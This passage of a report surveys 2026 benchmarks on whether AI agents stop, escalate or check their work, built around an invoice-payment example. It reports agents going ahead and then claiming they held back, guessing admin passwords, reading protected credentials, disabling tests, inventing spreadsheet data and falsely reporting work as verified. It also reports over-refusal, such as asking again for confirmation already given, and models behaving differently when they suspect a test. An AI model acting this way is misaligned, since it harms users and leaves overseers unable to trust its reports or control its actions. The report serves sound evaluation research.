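- **Missed-stop rate:** missed stops ÷ all runs with a trigger
- **False-stop rate:** false stops ÷ all runs without a trigger
- **Late-stop rate:** runs in which the agent committed and only then reported the problem ÷ all runs with a trigger
- **Right-reason rate:** runs in which it stopped in time and named the actual trigger ÷ all runs with a trigger

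Late stops are a subset of missed stops, but they are worth counting separately because reporting a mismatch soon after payment may help the company recover its money. Suppose an agent works through 100 pairs. It pays nine of the mismatched invoices without comment, pays three and then reports the mismatch, and stops on the other 88, giving the right reason for 80. It also stops on four normal invoices. Its missed-stop rate is 12%, its late-stop rate 3%, its right-reason rate 80% and its false-stop rate 4%.

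The eight times the agent stopped for a wrong reason could be luck. If it stopped because an amount looked large, it would pay a smaller invoice with the same mismatch. Even when the agent gives the correct reason, it may have come up with that reason after deciding to stop, so the test still needs to change the bank details and the email separately.

An agent can also avoid a bad payment by falling silent. Liu and colleagues don't count this as a successful stop. They require a refusal or a question, because otherwise nobody knows that the work needs attention.

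Two agents may have different rates because one can tell good invoices from bad ones more reliably, or merely because it is readier to stop. Liu and colleagues separate these with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of triggers stopped) − z(share of normal cases stopped)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. An agent that stops on 90% of mismatched invoices and 10% of normal ones has a d′ of about 2.6. So does one that stops on 60% and 1%. The two agents distinguish mismatched invoices from normal ones about equally well, but the second needs stronger evidence of a mismatch before it stops.

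### Was it the agent or the software?

A company's payment software may block any transfer to an unknown account. This is a sensible protection, but it can make an agent look careful when it isn't. Chen and colleagues ran one version of their test in which the control software, not the agent, wrote the message abandoning a task. Under a simple score, the agent got credit for 53 of 64 impossible tasks. Its score fell to zero when they counted only messages it had written itself.

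The tester should record how often the agent tries to make a bad payment and how often one gets through. If the agent tries on 10% of mismatched invoices and the software blocks 99% of those attempts, about one bad payment will get through every 50 months. If the company then connects the agent through a plugin that bypasses the software, the agent will make two bad payments a month.

### How many planted faults are enough?

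If an agent misses 5% of mismatches, the probability that it catches n in a row is 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 mismatches and 4.8% for 59. So if the agent catches all 59, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. If it misses one, the tester needs 93 mismatches in total to support the same statement. Lower rates require much larger tests:

| Miss rate to rule out | Planted faults needed, with no misses |
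|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the rate. Waiting for 59 mismatches to occur naturally would take about three months, and at a 5% miss rate the check would still miss one mismatched payment a month.

The same calculation applies to false stops. One of Mohammadi's judges raised no false alarms on 100 fault-free runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate still went up to 3.6%. (The interval is two-sided, so its upper limit is slightly higher than the method above would give.) At that rate, the invoice agent would make about 35 unnecessary stops a month, compared with 20 real mismatches.

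These figures assume independent cases that resemble the ones the agent will meet. A check that passes on 59 invoices with completely different account numbers may still miss swapped digits, which need their own 59 cases. Running one invoice 59 times doesn't replace testing 59 different ones, but a few repeats help show whether the result varies. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times on the same tasks, its result changed on 16.2% of the tasks where it should have stopped.

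### Balancing missed and false stops

Paired scores treat a missed stop and a false stop as equally bad, which is rarely true. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give a rule for a single decision. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × the cost of an error on average, while handing over always costs the same. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

p < 1 − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error)

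If a bad payment again costs 500 times as much as a phone call, the agent should pay only when it is at least 99.8% sure. Only 98% of unchecked invoices are fine, so an agent that can't compare bank details should hand over every invoice. That would take 1,000 phone calls a month, while paying every invoice would cost as much as 10,000 calls.

The rule assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate, but most of the models in the study were overconfident. A company can instead use the error rates from its own test. Suppose agent A misses 5% of mismatches and wrongly stops 1% of good invoices, while agent B misses 1% and wrongly stops 6%. Each month, B makes 0.8 fewer bad payments than A but 49 more false stops. B is the better choice if a bad payment costs more than about 61 false stops. If it costs as much as 500, B is clearly better, provided the supervisor still checks each stop properly.

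### Where the right answers come from

For account numbers, the tester knows the right answer because she planted the fault. For an oddly worded email, there may be no written rule, so she needs experts to judge it. They should decide separately before they discuss the case, and give their reasons. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) reports that experts' decisions to grant disability certificates bore no significant relation to their own ratings of how well the applicants functioned. Such experts would give the tester decisions without a rule that explains them.

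A majority vote helps only if each expert is usually right. If a panel of five clerks judge a case independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But if each notices swapped digits only 40% of the time, the majority will notice them 32% of the time. The panel should therefore not decide questions that a simple comparison can settle, such as whether digits were swapped.

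Sometimes experts disagree because the case is unclear. If three of five experienced clerks would stop, marking "pay" as wrong penalises the agent for agreeing with the other two. It is fairer to score only the cases on which nearly everyone agrees, and to compare the agent's stopping rate with the panel's on the rest. The tester should report how many cases were contested, since leaving them out makes the test easier. Rosset and colleagues compare their judge with human disagreement in this way, and find that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

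Company records can supply answers too. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used large collections of real decisions, including loan approvals. But an approval records the lender's decision, not whether the borrower repaid, so an agent that matches it may be copying a mistake. Outcomes are better evidence but are often missing. The company learns whether a stopped invoice was fraudulent only if somebody investigates it, and a payment that drew no complaint may be an unnoticed fraud.

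### Testing the test

*Mutation testing*, a method from software engineering, measures how good a test is by planting faults in the program and counting how many the test catches. The obvious way to do this for the invoice agent is to delete the line about bank details from the skill file. If the share of correct pairs falls from 95% to 10%, the agent was relying on that line. If it stays at 95%, the model may already have known to compare bank details, or the altered invoices may contain a giveaway such as a different typeface. *AgentAssay* (2026) adds that a test should react to a missing instruction but not to a harmless change of wording.

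Ordinary tests often miss changes to a workflow, such as the removal of a restriction on which tools an agent can use. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 altered versions of ten workflows. The best ordinary set of tests scored 71.7% when checking for changes in how the agents worked together, but only 55.9% when checking for calls to forbidden tools.

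Judges need testing too. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), two judges that could see the full trace had to spot runs in which the agent's claims contradicted the final state. Both flagged the faultless versions of the runs more often than the faulty ones.

### Does the agent know it is being tested?

An agent that recognises a test might check more carefully than it does at work. Pairing doesn't prevent this, because a more careful agent gets both halves of a pair right. The evidence on whether models behave this way is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness of a test had little effect on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. A talk on FAR.AI's website, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that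 when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

Testers can search an agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. *Trilemma* (2026) counts remarks that call the situation a test, mention a grader or treat the company as fictional. But an agent can change its behaviour without saying why. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code differently in settings that looked like tests. They then removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning. One model's behaviour still differed by 7 percentage points between test-like and ordinary settings, and a smaller model's by 65 points.

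None of these studies involved payments, so the tester must measure the effect directly. She can run the same pairs twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as a supplier called Test Company, and once with details from real invoices. If the agent catches more mismatches in the obvious version, the realistic score may also be too high. Each invoice should have its own session, because an agent that sees 20 mismatches among 40 invoices has good reason to suspect a test. The most realistic test is to run the agent on copies of the day's incoming invoices, with payments blocked as in the clerk's tests.

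## How current agents perform when they should check or stop

Nobody seems to have published results for a payment test like this one, but several groups tested agents in 2026 on tasks that an agent should sometimes refuse, pause or hand over. Most of these tests measure general restraint, where the agent has to recognize a reason to stop by itself, whereas the invoice agent has a particular check to apply.

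### Matched tasks with and without a reason to stop

AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has 263 pairs of tasks set in 42 simulated environments with 541 tools in total. The researchers tested 17 models on every pair, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 59.5% of pairs right, and Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Thirteen models scored below 50%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have declined.

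The benchmark has eight kinds of trigger, and the averages across the 17 models differ a great deal:

| Trigger | When the agent can see it | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a tool the task needs | Before starting | 67% |
| An essential tool fails | During the work | 56% |
| A new risk comes to light | During the work | 55% |
| The request leaves out a necessary detail | Before starting | 51% |
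| The request is ambiguous | Before starting | 39% |
| The action has high stakes | Before starting | 36% |
| The instructions contradict each other | Before starting | 33% |
| Two pieces of evidence conflict | During the work | 28% |

The clerk's mismatch belongs in the bottom row because an agent can discover that the two records disagree only by opening both. The best model on that row's pairs, Opus 4.7, got only 40% of them right. The agents could usually do the normal version, and failed mainly by carrying on with the altered one. A missing tool is probably easier to handle because it blocks the task, whereas an agent can still click the Pay button when the bank details conflict.

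Agents also refused about as often on tasks that altered data (63.0% of runs) as on tasks that only asked for information (62.0%). People normally slow down before a commit action, but these results don't show that agents do.

### Stopping after the damage

Some agents do stop, but too late. In one task, the user wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the traveller without a seat. Liu and colleagues call this *post-hoc abstention*. They found it by comparing the log of actions with the agent's final message:

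| What the agent did when it should have abstained | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then said it had held back | 2.6% |

The bottom row has the fewest runs, 115, but they are the most misleading, since a supervisor who reads only the message will think nothing happened. OpenAI's models account for about half of them. On tasks that changed data, about 10% of GPT-5.1's runs and about 9% of GPT-5.2's were of this kind.

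The researchers also describe cases where luck prevented the damage. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

### Does a more capable agent stop more reliably?

The AgentAbstain results give only weak support for expecting the next model to fix the problem. For each of 17 models, Liu and colleagues measured the correlation between completing the normal version of a task and declining the altered one. The correlation averaged −0.10 and was negative for 15 of the models.

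A slightly negative correlation can arise even if skill doesn't make agents reckless. An agent that is readier to act on some tasks than others will tend to do well on the normal version of those tasks and badly on the altered one. But the correlation isn't clearly positive, as it should be if skill brought restraint.

Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks but worse at declining them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 tied for the highest paired score. Gemini completed 90.5% of normal tasks and declined 65.4% of altered ones, while Opus completed 76.5% and declined 79.0%. Despite the tie, Opus would be the better choice for paying invoices because it declined more of the altered tasks.

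There are some results for later models. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, built 60 pairs in which the request stays the same and a change in the environment makes it impossible. They tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Impossible tasks declined | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0% | 38.3% |
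| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 35.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.7% | 3.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on AgentAbstain but scored only 35.0% on this benchmark, so scores from the two can't be compared directly. GPT-6 Astra made real progress, scoring twice as high as Gemini here, but Claude Opus 5, also a recent model, scored barely higher than Gemini. With 60 pairs, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable.

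Newer models can also stop too readily. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about four decades of satellite images and lets them reply that the evidence is insufficient. That reply was correct in 36 runs per model. GPT-6 Astra gave it in all 36, but also in 38.8% of runs on answerable questions that required recognising something in an image, usually without having opened one. GPT-6 Sol gave it in 35 of the 36 runs and wrongly gave up in only 4.6% of the recognition runs. So an agent can decline nearly all the questions it should without often giving up on answerable ones.

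### Noticing without acting

An agent may fail to stop because it misses the trigger for stopping, or because it notices the trigger and continues. AgentAbstain's logs support the second explanation. In tasks where the trigger appeared partway through, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned it to the agent. In one case, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content anyway.

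Still, a model can miss a trigger that appears in a tool's output. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen and colleagues measured recognizing an obstacle separately from handling it. They gave GPT-5.5 64 blocked command-line tasks, such as recovering 11 records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks but handled only 26 of those correctly. To count as correct, it had to abandon the task itself in the required way, give the right reason and not make up a result. Some of the other 28 runs may therefore have failed on a formality, and the gap would be smaller under a looser definition.

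Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied how long agents carry on. They introduced faults that only someone with higher privileges could fix, such as a read-only folder, into 102 software repair tasks. For each kind of fault, they defined what an agent had to see before it could know it was stuck. Agents typically saw this after seven or eight of the 80 steps they were allowed.

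Across eight models, 98.6% of runs with a fault that required outside help reached the point where the agent needed that help, but 33.5% kept going until they ran out of steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords, read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every such attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

That 98.6% is probably far too high for the invoice task. An agent that can't save a file gets an error message every time it tries, but a mismatched invoice produces no error, so an agent that never compares the numbers may never detect the mismatch.

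*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on quality-control analysis in which they have to do the check themselves. In one case, they had to calculate whether two measurement studies were reliable, and the second study failed. All 13 agents calculated the result correctly, reported the failure and analysed the production data anyway. When the instructions said that stopping was allowed, only two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, stopped. The researchers chose this one case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often agents continue after a failed check. But it does show that a check can appear in the trace with the right result and have no effect on what the agent does next.

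Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute this persistence to training that rewards finished tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, make a similar argument and call the tendency *compliance bias*. The explanation is plausible and fits the way dataset builders select successful runs, but neither study tested it by training otherwise identical models with and without a reward for stopping.

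### Instructions, tuning and software checkpoints

Luo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a general instruction about abstaining. It then declined 41 of the 60 impossible tasks, up from 37, but completed 38 of the possible ones, down from 41. The number of correct pairs fell by one, so the instruction mainly made the agent more likely to stop.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found a more dramatic version of the same problem. They wrote 120 hazardous scenarios, in which information, confirmation of an earlier step or the user's authorisation was missing, and 24 safe ones in which the user had supplied it. Seven models ran them without a policy, with a written policy, and with a checkpoint in the software that intercepts each action before it happens. In this table, the first figure is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent held back, and the second is the share of safe ones it completed:

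| Model | No policy | Written policy | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With the written policy, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 safe tasks. It kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on both measures with the same policy, so a company can't predict the effect without testing its own model. The checkpoint worked better for most models, though Llama did less useful work with it.

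These are older models, and 24 safe scenarios is a small sample. The checkpoint also had an advantage because it tests for the same three gaps that the researchers built into the scenarios. It would probably let the clerk's mismatched invoice through, since nothing is missing and her employer has authorised the payment. To catch the mismatch, someone would have to add a comparison of account numbers.

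Another approach is to tune the model's *harness* (the prompts, tools and control software around it) without changing the model itself. Chen and colleagues did this to make agents stop correctly on blocked tasks. On the command-line tasks used for tuning, the score rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. They didn't test the tuned harness on new blocked command-line tasks, so part of the improvement may be specific to the tasks used for tuning.

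On new retail tasks, tuning left the score on blocked tasks unchanged and cut the number of normal tasks the agent completed from 19 of 32 to nine. When the researchers tuned a harness for both kinds of task, the agent still completed 19 normal tasks and handled ten blocked ones correctly instead of eight, a difference that could easily be chance. Every version scored zero on the 11 new tasks where the problem, like the clerk's mismatch, became apparent only during the work.

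Luo and colleagues got better results on new tasks by creating harder cases each time the harness improved. GPT-5.6 Luna's paired score rose from 48.3% to 70.0%, and all 19 other models improved with the same harness, by 12.5 points on average. The changes included comparing evidence from different sources and checking constraints together before any consequential action, which is close to what the invoice agent needs. A simpler method, which created all its extra tasks from the original harness's failures, did slightly better on pairs (73.3%) but declined fewer impossible tasks.

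Giving agents a way to hand over work may matter as much as the instructions they receive. Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave agents a tool for escalating to a person and instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and unsafe requests made after the agent had enough evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Qwen3-Coder-30B hardly ever used the tool. Software that monitored for signs of a blockage and prompted the agent to review the remaining work helped that model more.

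When agents handed over a task, they nearly always named the obstacle, but 35.7% of their reports only partly described what they had done and tested so far. If an agent stopped while processing an invoice, such a report could leave the supervisor unsure whether the agent had already sent the payment.

### Work that agents wrongly report as finished

An agent also needs to check its work before declaring a task finished. StepFun's agents often finished too early, and studies of much larger systems report the same problem. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 command-line tasks that an agent based on Kimi K3 had failed. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of those cases it had seen a discrepancy but blamed it on something else. In the other 32, its own tests hadn't revealed a problem. Failing to detect a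 problem is a different fault from noticing one and carrying on, and a better check would help.

Many checks are too shallow. *DevicesWorld* (2026) reports that agents working across several devices often confirmed that a file existed without looking at its contents. The invoice agent would make the same mistake if it confirmed that a payment was on the outgoing list without reading the amount. *Soteria* (2026) describes 43 tasks in which Gemini 3 Flash was supposed to look at a folder before writing a file and reread the file afterwards. It broke at least one of these rules in 21 tasks. Software that planned the steps and enforced the rules eliminated the violations.

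Other agents check their work but ignore what they find. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) traced 21 false reports of completion. Six came after the agent had looked for the result and found nothing, and only one came without any attempt to look. Even a direct request to check may not help. In one of the 20,574 real programming sessions studied in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to verify a feature item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, it gave an error because a database column was missing.

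When agents have trouble reading the files they are given, they sometimes make up data or use other files instead. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang et al.) compares 48 recordings of people with 64 runs by four agent systems on the same 16 tasks. The agents took 88.3% less time on tasks that both they and the people completed, but their success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower. One agent couldn't read the figures on scanned bills, so it entered plausible made-up ones in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports it had been given and used different files from the web.

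The skilled workers in the study often checked intermediate results. Those who worked directly on the screen needed fewer separate checks, because they could see each change as they made it. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even design work, so they didn't automatically see the result of each change. An invoice agent that pays through a plugin doesn't either.

These agents date from 2025. Later ones read images better, but inaccurate reports have continued. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts the false claims in such reports by type and finds that 69.3% of the claims overstated what the agent had achieved.

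### Can agents pick up a check from demonstrations?

No published study appears to test whether an agent learned a particular check from demonstrations. The stopping benchmarks don't use demonstrations, and studies of demonstrations, including *Work2Skill*, mostly measure whether the agent completes the task.

The nearest result comes from robotics. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes training a robot to hold still when given a prohibited task, while it continues to practise permitted ones. After training with examples of holding still, the robot completed the prohibited task in 3.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.3% on another, compared with 99.7% and 100% without those examples. The robot learned to stop only because its training data contained stops, and the clerk's 980 successful payments contain none. Somebody had chosen and labelled the stops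 in the robot's training data, so the study doesn't show that a robot could infer when to stop from ordinary work.

Wang and colleagues gave an agent a description of how people had done the task with the scanned bills. The agent then opened the bills one at a time, as the people had, and produced a correct spreadsheet. This suggests that a demonstration can teach an agent to look at each document. But this was only one task, and looking at each bill was part of the work rather than a point where the agent might have to stop. On another task, where the agent couldn't navigate the files, the human workflow didn't help.

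*UI-Mate* describes a system that divides a recording into subtasks, each with a condition that shows when it is complete. The agent moves to the next subtask once it sees that condition on the screen. The researchers also trained the agent on demonstrations that partly or completely didn't match the screen, so that it wouldn't follow them blindly. Both ideas help with completion checks, but neither gives the agent a reason to abandon an invoice.

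Examples in a prompt may also make agents check more often. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) cites a benchmark by Li and others in which both examples and written policies made agents verify stored information more often. The benchmark also showed a gap between what agents said about verifying and what they did.

It wouldn't be difficult to test this directly by running the same agent on the paired invoices with no recordings, with recordings of successful payments, and with recordings that included stops. Any difference in the paired scores would come from the demonstrations. The check should be local, such as looking for the finance firm's letter in the shared folder, because a capable model may already know to compare bank details without being shown.

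### Why writing the check down may not be enough

Most of the methods for recovering a clerk's checks add a sentence to a skill file. That helps an agent that doesn't know what to look for, but it may not help one that looks, finds a mismatch and pays anyway.

The agent tested by Chen and colleagues correctly handled 26 of the 54 obstacles it recognised, or 48%. As a rough illustration, an invoice agent that noticed all 20 mismatches in a month and acted on the same share would stop about ten payments and make the other ten. Improving the comparison could not prevent those ten payments, because the agent already notices every mismatch.

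We can reasonably expect agents to do better with a skill file. In these benchmarks, the agent usually had to decide for itself whether an obstacle was serious enough to stop, whereas the clerk's entry specifies that the agent should not pay and who should receive the invoice. A specific rule leaves less to judge than a general instruction to be careful, and should cause fewer false stops. But the stopping benchmarks didn't compare the two, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

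Payment software can block a payment when the account numbers don't match, so the company doesn't have to rely on the agent's response. The agent then needs a clear way to pass the invoice to the supervisor, or it may look for a way around the block, as some of the programming agents did when they couldn't edit a file. A strangely worded email is harder to handle because recognising it takes judgement. The company could have a separate model read each email before a payment, with the power to hold the invoice, so that the agent trying to finish the task doesn't decide whether to continue.
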